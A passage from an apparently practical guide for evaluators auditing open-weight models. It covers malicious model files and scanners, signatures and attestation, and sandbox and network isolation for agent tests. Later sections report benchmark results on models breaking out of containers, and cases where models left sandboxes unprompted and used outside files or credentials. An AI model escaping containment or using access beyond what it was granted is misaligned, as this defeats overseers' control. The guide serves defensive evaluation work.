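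Real programs use much larger numbers, but llama.cpp had this kind of flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an overflow in its GGUF reader, which the developers fixed in July 2025. The fix missed some cases, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes another overflow in the same function, which let a malicious file write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. The developers fixed it in build b8146.

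Inspecting a GGUF file without running the model also carries some risk. In May 2026, a message on the oss-security mailing list, *Security Advisory* (2026), reported further flaws in both llama.cpp's main reader and the Python tool for reading the format. The message came from an individual researcher and is weaker evidence than the official records. Still, an evaluator should open an untrusted GGUF file on an isolated machine, even just to look at its template.

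### A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

None of these precautions helps if the evaluator runs a malicious script by hand. In May 2026, someone published a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the description was almost identical to OpenAI's. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a loader script.

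The script appeared to prepare a model, but on Windows it downloaded malware that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS that step failed without an error message, so an evaluator with a Linux server would have avoided infection only by luck. The `trust_remote_code` option made no difference, because users started the script themselves.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had apparently auto-generated names that fit one of two patterns. The download count is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people ran the malware, and a repository's popularity can be a poor sign that it is safe.

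Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical loader that another account had uploaded about two weeks earlier. Their names referred to models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which an evaluator might well search for. Following a link from the developer's website is safer than choosing the most popular search result.

### What to do with each file in the invented audit

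The evaluator can now decide how to handle each artifact. The table includes a loader script, although the invented repository has none, because a real repository might have one.

| File | Decision |
|---|---|
| Weights in pickle | Replace them with safetensors, from the developer or from a conversion on a disposable machine. |
| Custom Python code | Replace it with an established library's implementation. If there is none, read the code first and run it only in isolation. |
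| Configuration | Read it first. Refuse any entry that names code until someone has checked it. |
| Tokenizer | Load it with an established library if it contains only data. Treat a tokenizer in Python as custom code. |
| Chat template | Read it first, then run it in Jinja's restricted mode. |
| Loader or set-up script | Refuse it, and load the model with an established library. |

Some models will need an exception. For example, if a loader script does something essential, the evaluator can read it and treat it as custom code. The published report should list these changes too, since another team using the original files might get different results.

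### How a replacement can change the result

Models are trained with a particular template and can perform worse with a different one. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) reports an attempt to move Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to a new template through further training on 10,000 examples. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 41.2 to 28.8. The extra training may explain part of the drop, so the template's effect is uncertain. An evaluator who made a similar change could still mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

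Templates can improve or worsen safety results. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mismatched template led models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. In their own tests, a template with safety instructions and a similar system prompt together raised refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%. They tested only one model from each family, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

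The right template therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Tests with the developer's template show how the model behaves for people who use the release unchanged. Tests with a plain template in the same format, without added safety instructions, show how it behaves once a user removes those instructions, which anyone with the files can do. An evaluator with time for only one full run should probably use the developer's template, then repeat a sample of the tests with the plain one and report both results.

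Replacing custom code raises a similar problem, because a small difference in how a program applies the weights can change the answers. The evaluator can run the developer's code in isolation, give it and the replacement the same tokens at the same numerical precision, and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. Rounding normally causes tiny differences. A large difference could come from a mistake in the replacement or from something unusual in the developer's code, and the evaluator needs to know which before publishing a score. Even if the results match closely, the comparison covers only the inputs the evaluator tried, so code triggered by a rare phrase could still go unnoticed.

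## Scanning files and confirming which model was received

The evaluator in the invented audit has so far judged each file by reading it. Scanners can do some of that work by searching files for malicious code. The evaluator can also use hashes and signatures to confirm that the files are the ones the developer published.

### What scanners look for

Hugging Face scans every file that people upload. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scan that, without running the pickle file, lists the functions and types it would import and highlights any that look suspicious. The site also shows results from security companies such as JFrog and Protect AI. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would appear there too. Evaluators can run some scanners on their own machines, including PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses), ModelScan and Fickling.

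These three mostly judge a pickle file by the names of the functions it refers to. A denylist flags names that someone has marked as dangerous, so it misses any dangerous function nobody thought to list. An allowlist, which PyTorch's restricted loader also uses, flags every name it doesn't include. Qin and colleagues, whose survey of pickle files appears above, tested the three scanners on 715 files, 706 of them harmless:

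| Scanner | Method | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it flagged, among those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling's default allowlist contains only a few of Python's built-in types, so Fickling flags almost any real model. Most of the test files had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and they may have been harder to scan than usual.

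A function's name is often poor evidence of what a file will do. For example, `getattr` fetches part of an object by name. YOLO image model files use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues surveyed popular repositories and found 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. JFrog estimated that more than 96% of the models marked unsafe by pickle scanning on Hugging Face were false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but its estimate is consistent with what Qin and colleagues found.

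Companies also disagree about what a scanner should flag. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that its scanner treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for. That is useful to an auditor deciding whether to isolate a file, but less useful for finding malware. Some warnings do identify malware. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote-control malware when someone loaded them, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them.

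A scanner can reduce false alarms by checking how a file uses a function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, works through the pickle instructions without running the risky ones. It records what the file would do with each unfamiliar function and gives that record to a language model, which judges whether the file is malicious. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the team's benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. Because the team also built the benchmark, an independent test might be less favourable.

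Another option is to run the model and watch what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduced ModelShield, which loads and runs a model while recording its requests to the operating system's kernel. On the files from the PickleBall study, it raised no false alarms but detected only 47 of the 84 malicious models. Many of the files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran, such as the 16 that only printed a message. Others needed software that wasn't installed. ModelShield has to run malicious code to detect it, so an evaluator should use it only on an isolated machine.

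### SafePickle

A scanner can also learn from examples. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, February 2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious pickle files from the mix of instructions they contain. For each type of instruction, it divides the count by the total number of instructions in the file. If a file has 500 instructions and 10 of them are REDUCE, which calls a function, its value for REDUCE is 0.02. The classifier receives only these fractions, which don't show which functions the file calls or in what order.

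The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious. They labelled the files by converting the pickle instructions into ordinary Python code and inspecting it. The best classifier, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test set and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. Judging from these percentages, the test set held only about 16 malicious files, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

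SafePickle's reported F1 score was 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But the 90% appears to average two F1 scores, one for malicious files and a much higher one for harmless files, while the other scanners' scores cover malicious files only. For malicious files alone, SafePickle would score about 82%, which is still a clear lead.

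The classifier lost its lead on other data. When Ohayon and colleagues tried it on the PickleBall files, it caught 93% of the malicious models but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97.2% and cleared 92.6%. The researchers released their data but not their code, which makes the result harder to check.

Test results for established scanners can be just as unstable. ModelScan cleared 94% of the harmless PickleBall models in Ali and Case's test, but none in a test by Ohayon and colleagues on nearly the same files. Ohayon's team counted any reported issue as an alarm, which may explain some of the difference. Before adopting a scanner, an evaluator should try it on a few models they know to be harmless.

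### Two malicious models that Hugging Face did not flag

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on Hugging Face contained code that would give an outsider control of any computer that ran it. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe. This could happen because PickleScan, one of those scanners, read pickle files differently from the software that loads them. It could stop scanning a damaged file that the loader would still partly run. ReversingLabs also thought that the models' unusual packaging had probably kept PickleScan from examining them.

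Hugging Face removed both models in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new technique than an attack on particular victims.

The case shows why an evaluator should treat a scanner error as a failed check. A scanner can also fail without reporting an error. Digregorio and colleagues found that one scanner on Hugging Face reported "No issue" for a format it did not support. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of three scanners, therefore measures how often a scanner reaches a verdict separately from how often the verdict is right. Even a completed scan offers limited assurance, because a determined attacker can evade scanners.

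### How much an alarm or a clean scan tells the evaluator

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 files are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless files | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of about 109 alarms, or roughly 8%, are real. The scanner is fairly accurate, but harmless files are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the malicious ones. One malicious file still gets through, but a clean scan lowers the chance that a file is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

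The same scanner's alarms would be much more reliable for a suspicious batch. If 1,000 of the 10,000 files were malicious, it would raise 900 true alarms and 90 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be real. An evaluator should therefore take an alarm more seriously when there are other warning signs, such as an unknown publisher or a weight file far too small for the model.

Real scans can produce an even lower share of true alarms than the first example. Ali and Case ran four conventional scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which manual inspection confirmed 8 (1.4%) as malicious. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8. In a larger scan of 145,000 models from three hubs, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, but its misses in the smaller sample suggest the true number was higher.

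One of the 41 had been online for three days without a warning and had 108 downloads. Its description implied about 300 MB of weights, but the weight file was about 10 KB. Anyone who compared the two sizes would have had good reason not to load it.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a kind of checksum. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If the evaluator's hash matches the developer's, the two files are almost certainly identical. But the evaluator has to get the developer's hash from somewhere an attacker couldn't have changed it, because an attacker who replaced the file might also have replaced a hash listed beside the download.

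A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Models consist of many files, so a signature on the weights alone would not reveal a replaced chat template. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers a whole release. The developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

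NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. If a developer hasn't signed a release, the evaluator can still record its hashes on arrival, which at least makes later changes detectable.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. Like a matching checksum, it doesn't prove that the files are harmless. The evaluator also has to check that the signer is the company they expected, because the publisher of a fake repository could sign it with their own key.

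The evaluator in the invented audit should check any signature before changing the files. Converting the weights from pickle to safetensors produces a new file with a new hash, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The evaluator should keep the original files and record both sets of hashes, so others can trace the tested copy back to the release.

### Hardware attestation

Hashes and signatures identify files, but they can't show which file a distant server has loaded. Hardware attestation can. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted to keep out even the machine's operator. A secure chip signs a statement of what software the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to link an audit result to a particular model:

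1. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
2. The enclave computes hashes of everything it received and runs the test.
3. The chip signs a statement that connects those hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
4. Later, a service running in an enclave can prove to its users that it has loaded a model with the same hash.

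This kind of attestation can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, even if the developer and auditor don't trust each other. It can't prove that the test was any good, so a model with a hidden backdoor would still receive a valid attestation for its normal scores.

Everyone involved must also trust the hardware maker, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. The prototype was also slow and expensive. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors that support enclaves to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times that of ordinary use.

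### Testing one precision and deploying another

Quantized copies of a model often have weights rounded from 16 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If those values ran from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 would become 0.3. Rounding to 4 bits shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 GB to about 4 GB, but billions of small changes can alter the model's answers.

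Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in their enclave and a 16-bit copy on a graphics processor. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% and the 16-bit copy 58.9%. Rounding to 4 bits may explain only part of this gap, because the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could handle, and chance could account for several points. On a different test with 500 prompts, the copies gave toxic answers in 2.4% and 2.6% of cases. That is about 12 answers against 13, far too few to show whether rounding affected safety.

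A 4-bit copy has a different hash from the original, whether or not it behaves differently. *Attestable Audits* includes a way to certify that a rounded file came from a particular original, but the auditor still has to test whether the two behave alike. If most people will use the 4-bit copy, the auditor should test that copy, or at least repeat a sample of the tests on it.

### Checking a model behind an API

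Users of an API can't hash the model, and most providers offer no attestation, so users have to infer which model they are using from its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy in telling entirely different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself was also unreliable, because it might give its family name but rarely gave its size or precision correctly.

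More sensitive tests can wrongly flag honest providers. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied services for coding agents, whose providers may legitimately change the system prompt or turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Three of the six existing tests they tried rejected every honest service with reasoning turned off.

The paper's own method, CertClaim, compares a service with every configuration the provider is allowed to use, and rejects the provider's claim only if no configuration is consistent with all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, the rate of false accusations was 68.6% when using the default configuration alone and 1.4% with CertClaim. CertClaim also detected a 4-bit copy and a copy with its refusals removed. But it needs a complete list of allowed configurations and a trustworthy copy of the model.

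Lu and colleagues also found that three of the allowed configurations changed the agent's behaviour on coding tasks more than removing the model's refusals did. This is plausible, since ordinary coding tasks rarely call for a refusal. An audit of one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the weights are identical. An auditor assessing a service should ask the provider which configurations it will use and test the ones that differ most. The published report should give the system prompt, reasoning setting, template and numerical precision for each result, and the hash of the weights if the auditor has access to them.

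## Isolating the machine that runs the model's commands

The evaluator in the invented audit has checked the files and can now start the agent tests. The model will write commands during these tests, so the evaluator must choose which computer runs them and limit what a command could reach from it.

### What runs inside the sandbox

Suppose an agent's task is to count the lines in a log file that contain the word "error". The model replies with a request to search the file. In Inspect, the runner then sends a search command into the sandbox. The command prints "12", and the runner adds this output to the conversation before calling the model again.

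Like the model, much of the test's other code stays outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, explains that the code for tools, agents and scorers runs in the main evaluation process. Only the work that this code sends to the sandbox runs there:

| Part of the test | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| The model | A model server or a provider's service |
| Code for tools, agents and scorers | The runner |
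| Commands that the model requests | The sandbox, if the tool sends them there |

A badly written tool can let a model bypass the sandbox. For example, a calculator tool might pass the model's text to Python to work out a sum. If the tool does this in the runner instead of the sandbox, any hostile code in the text runs with all of the runner's permissions, whereas in the sandbox it could damage only the sandbox. An evaluator should read the code of any custom tool before giving it to an untrusted model.

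Keeping the runner outside the sandbox protects whatever the runner holds. METR runs its Inspect evaluations with its own system, Hawk. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The runner makes every call to the model using a short-lived login token, and the sandbox contains no key for the model.

Data still has to come back from the sandbox, and AISI worries that it could carry an attack on Inspect's own Python code. The output of a command, or a file left by the agent, might contain something that a program outside the sandbox interprets as instructions. AISI calls this an injection attack and was considering defences when it released its sandboxing tools.

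Inspect already limits the size of the files and command output it returns from the sandbox. It raises an error if the runner tries to read a file larger than 100 MB. If a command prints more than 10 MB, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report success, so a scorer could miss the beginning without any warning. The documentation suggests writing long output to a file and reading the file instead.

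The account that the runner uses to read files also matters. If a tool reads files for the agent from the root account, which can open almost anything in the sandbox, the agent may see a hidden answer that it couldn't open itself. UK AISI advises reading files from the same account that the agent's other tools use.

Folders shared between the sandbox and the host machine are another weak point. An agent that can write to such a folder might change the settings for later tests to give them more privileges. Inspect blocks writable shared folders in its Docker sandboxes unless the evaluator explicitly allows them.

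### Three kinds of isolation

AISI's guidance on sandboxing classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model has, and whether it can run code
- **Host:** how well the sandbox keeps the model from reaching or damaging the machine underneath
- **Network:** which other systems the model can contact, including the internet

Strong isolation on one axis doesn't make up for weak isolation on another. An agent in a well-protected virtual machine can still attack a stranger's website if it has unrestricted internet access. A multiple-choice test can avoid both host and network risks by giving the model no tools, but most agent tests need at least a command line, so their safety depends on how well the host and network are isolated.

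AISI released plugins for Inspect that provide different levels of host isolation. One uses Docker, the most common container software, and another uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines. A third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt these tools, so a flaw in Inspect's design could affect several leading evaluators.

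### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A system call is a request that a program makes to the kernel, such as to open a file. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

In an ordinary container, the host machine's kernel handles the system calls made by the model's commands. gVisor handles them with an imitation kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host, so an attack written for the real Linux kernel reaches gVisor's code instead. In a small virtual machine, or microVM, the virtual machine's own kernel handles the calls.

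| Kind of sandbox | Kernel that answers | What an attacker controls after taking over that kernel | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host and every sandbox on it | Few |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation kernel | The gVisor program, which has limited access to the host | Extra work for each system call, and no GPU in Hawk |
| Small virtual machine | Its own | That virtual machine | Fixed memory, some incompatible programs, and no GPU in Hawk |

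An attacker in either of the last two needs another flaw to reach the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not consider containers alone a strong security boundary. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary privileges. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that takes a similar approach, giving each coding agent a microVM with its own kernel.

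The small evaluator can do this by running Docker inside a rented virtual machine. The runner should be on a different machine, because an agent that escapes its container could otherwise reach the runner and its credentials without getting past the hypervisor.

Stronger isolation can also change test results. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the guide to Hawk's settings, lists programs that fail in Hawk's microVMs. These include most 32-bit programs and, in one type of microVM, web browsers that try to create their own sandbox. An agent that needs such a program will fail the task for reasons unrelated to its ability.

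gVisor can mislead evaluators in the opposite direction. It imitates some system controls that ordinary containers lock, so an agent may appear to have gained dangerous powers when it has only changed the imitation. METR advises evaluators who test for break-outs to check whether the agent actually reached the host.

### A slow case in Hawk

One of Hawk's options uses Kata, open-source software that runs containers inside microVMs. On Kata's "lockdown" network setting, every program has to wait until Hawk has recorded its start. METR measured a loop that started one program after another on half a processor. The loop started about 35 programs a second on lockdown and about 410 on the "open" setting, where programs don't wait.

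A build that started 10,000 programs in sequence would take nearly five minutes at the lower rate and about 24 seconds at the higher one. Both settings use the same virtual machine, so the slowdown comes from recording each start, not from using a virtual machine. Starting programs one at a time is close to the worst case. With eight loops running at once, the totals were about 190 and 360 starts a second, and with 64 loops there was no difference.

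An agent with a strict time limit could still score lower in a locked-down sandbox. Before attributing the low score to the model, the evaluator can run a known correct solution in the same sandbox and check that it finishes in time.

### Hawk's standard and strict levels

As of early December 2026, Hawk has two isolation levels, standard and strict. Standard is the default unless the person who runs the installation has chosen strict.

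| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of sandbox | Usually an ordinary container | gVisor or a microVM |
| Powers of the root account | The usual set for a container | Six limited powers |
| Gaining extra privileges | Possible | Blocked |
| Internet access | None unless the task asks for it | None unless the evaluator's settings allow it |

Even at the standard level, Hawk creates a fresh sandbox for every attempt at a task and destroys it afterwards, so an agent can't leave anything there for the next attempt. The sandbox can't access the container software's controls and lacks the system privilege that most container escapes need.

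If Hawk can't apply one of the strict controls, it doesn't start the test. For example, it stops with an error if the cluster has no suitable runtime, or if a task requests internet access that the evaluator hasn't allowed. This avoids a problem in vLLM and Diffusers, which sometimes ran a repository's code after the user had refused permission. Running with weaker controls without warning would be particularly bad in an audit, because the evaluator might publish a description of safeguards that were never on.

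"Strict" doesn't always mean the same runtime, though. Some installations use microVMs by default but switch to gVisor for certain tasks, such as those that need a separate storage volume, and the runner's log records the reason for the switch. A published report should therefore name the runtime that Hawk used.

### The ban on Inspect's local sandbox

Inspect's `local` option provides no isolation, although it sounds like a sandbox. It runs the model's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* says to use it only when the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox.

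Hawk bans the `local` option, which would run the model's commands as the runner's own user, with access to the runner's credentials and files. Hawk's users can't override the ban. Hawk checks for `local` in the settings of the task and of each test question, and also disables it in the runner itself in case something turns it on later.

Evaluators without Hawk can adopt the same rule. A researcher may choose `local` to get a test working on a laptop and then forget to change it before testing an untrusted model, so a program that won't start with that setting is safer than a written reminder.

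### Checks that the cluster enforces

Some of Hawk's checks run outside the runner. The runner normally checks a task's settings before asking Kubernetes to start a pod, which is a group of containers. But METR assumes that hostile task code could skip the runner's checks and send its own request to Kubernetes.

The cluster itself therefore checks the final settings of every pod. It rejects any pod whose settings would give it full privileges, access to the host's folders or a view of the host's running programs. It also rejects any setting that METR hasn't reviewed, so a new Kubernetes feature stays blocked until someone has considered its risks. METR says the runner's own checks provide quick, clear error messages but don't protect against a malicious runner.

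The cluster's checks cover only part of the strict level. They don't force a pod to use gVisor or a microVM, and they don't enforce the evaluator's choice of network access. Someone who took over the runner could therefore request an ordinary container, and might also be able to change the sandbox's network rules.

METR also says that the Python code of tasks, and of scanners that search transcripts, still runs in the runner process. Banning `local` doesn't isolate that code or stop it from starting other programs.

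If the small evaluator downloads a stranger's benchmark, the agent's commands may run in an excellent sandbox while the benchmark's own code runs on the machine that holds the evaluator's credentials. The evaluator should read that code and pin its version, as they would with a model's custom code, and give the benchmark runner only the credentials the test needs. Putting the runner in a separate virtual machine would also keep hostile benchmark code away from the evaluator's other work.

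### The GPU gap

Hawk's strongest sandboxes don't work with graphics processors (GPUs), which large models need to run at a reasonable speed. At the strict level, Hawk rejects any part of a task that requests a GPU unless the evaluator makes an exception. With an exception, that part runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel but keeps the other strict controls. The rest of the task keeps its stronger sandbox.

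This affects agent tasks that involve training a model. It would also affect an evaluator who wanted to run the audited model itself inside one of these sandboxes, or to do interpretability work on it. In the invented audit, the model server is the program most likely to run the developer's custom Python code, and it needs a GPU. So an evaluator could easily put the agent's commands in a microVM and leave the developer's code with much weaker isolation.

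For tasks that combine a GPU with untrusted code, METR suggests removing internet access, monitoring more closely, having a person approve the agent's actions, or using dedicated machines. A dedicated machine is probably simplest for a small evaluator. Rented GPU servers are often virtual machines already. The evaluator can reserve one for the audited model, keep credentials and other work off it, and delete it after the audit. The runner and the agent's sandbox can be on other machines, since the runner only needs to exchange text with the model server.

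### How well models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well models can break out of containers. The test puts a container inside a virtual machine and hides a string of text in the virtual machine but outside the container. A model that finds the string has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine, separate from the evaluator's systems.

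Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness. Four involve Kubernetes, eight involve the container's settings or the software that runs it, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. The easiest are simple configuration mistakes that a professional could exploit in under 10 minutes, and the hardest would take one to two hours.

The researchers told the models that they were in a container and should escape, but not which weakness it had. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Overall results for five of the models were:

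| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 16% | 9–24% |

Opus 4.5's success rate depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts at the seven tasks of medium difficulty and in none of its attempts at the five harder ones. Its overall rate of 49% implies that it succeeded in all 30 attempts at the six easiest. Many attempts cost only about $1, so a model could try repeatedly at little expense.

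GPT-5.2's lower score may partly reflect reluctance. In 92% of its failed attempts, it stopped before using up its tokens, and it often asked for authorisation or declined to continue. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it was unable to escape.

### Newer models and the limits of the benchmark

The benchmark became too easy within months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in all 18 tasks. Their update compares this with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, although the original results give 49%. The comparison also overstates the difference, because the Mythos figure counts tasks solved at least once, while the Opus figure counts successful attempts.

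Mythos Preview failed 14 times. If it made five attempts at each task, as the earlier models did, it succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, or about 84%. It failed each time because it crashed its own sandbox during an attack. The researchers counted these crashes as failures because a crash in real use would end the attempt and attract attention. That reasoning holds only if someone investigates the crash, so an evaluator should treat an unexplained sandbox crash as a possible attack before restarting the test.

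The results don't show how likely a model is to escape from a well-maintained container. The researchers added the weaknesses, and nobody monitored the models or tried to stop them. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every escape in the original results used a weakness that was already public. The benchmark also leaves out attacks on hypervisors, so it provides no evidence about how well microVMs would contain a model.

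Still, the easy tasks resemble mistakes that evaluators make, such as giving a container full privileges or access to Docker's controls. Hawk's cluster would reject both, but an evaluator who uses Inspect with Docker has to check for them, because Inspect's protection against writable shared folders doesn't cover them.

The researchers were careful, but while building the benchmark they still found four unintended escape routes. Two relied on default login details left in the virtual machine, and the other two used kernel flaws that belonged to different tasks. The researchers replaced the login details and closed the other routes.

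Security updates protect against known flaws, but Inspect checks only whether Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs. Evaluators have to install security updates for Docker, the software underneath it and the host's operating system themselves.

Even a fully updated container may not be enough to isolate the latest models, which are increasingly good at finding flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mozilla also uses the model to look for bugs in Firefox. This skill at finding flaws is a good reason to put a hypervisor between a capable agent and anything valuable.

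### Whether models leave a sandbox without being told to

Models in SandboxEscapeBench are told to escape, but models have also left sandboxes without being told to. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 in which the model found Docker's controls exposed on the host and used them to read protected files. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox and read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

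In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, as Pogorelec reports. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test of this kind in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine task and leaves something useful outside a flawed sandbox. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some task descriptions add urgency, but none tells the model to leave the sandbox or gives it permission. A hardened outer sandbox contains any escape.

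Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable claim to permission. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in 0.6–1.6%. Across 1,700 scenarios, that would be roughly 360 to 540 attempts to reach outside and 10 to 27 cases of misuse. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives a misuse rate of 25.8% for Mythos 5. The earlier figures of 3.1%, 3.3% and 39% are higher, perhaps because they count outside files and credentials more broadly.

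These rates don't measure how likely a model is to escape in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose tempting situations, supplied the flaws and turned off the safeguards that its products normally have. The rates also can't show whether a model could break through a sound sandbox. A model that suspected it was being tested might have behaved better than it otherwise would. An auditor who tests another company's model has no reason to assume it would behave like Claude.

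In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When Anthropic combined this prompt with a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic still considers proper configuration and updates necessary.

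An auditor who only wants to measure a model's skills can reasonably add such instructions. But if the audit tests whether the model respects unstated limits, the instructions would hide the behaviour under study, so the auditor should leave them out and rely on a strong outer sandbox.

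## Controlling network access and shared services

The evaluator in the invented audit also has to decide which other computers the sandbox may contact. In 2026, models being tested at several organisations attacked real companies or people over the internet, mostly through connections that someone had left open by mistake or opened on purpose.

### Four ways to set up the network

Suppose an agent needs a Python package that isn't in its sandbox. What happens when it tries to install the package depends on the rules for egress, the traffic that leaves the test environment:

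- With no network, the installation fails. The evaluator has to put everything the task needs into the sandbox beforehand.
- With a list of named hosts, the request goes to a proxy, a program that passes on requests to approved hosts and refuses the rest.
- With a package mirror, the request goes to a server on the evaluator's own network that supplies copies of public packages.
- With open internet, the request goes straight to the public package site, and the agent can contact any other site in the same way.

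Running the agent without network access is the safest choice but takes the most preparation. If the evaluator forgets to install a package, the task may become impossible, and the agent's failure will look like a lack of ability.

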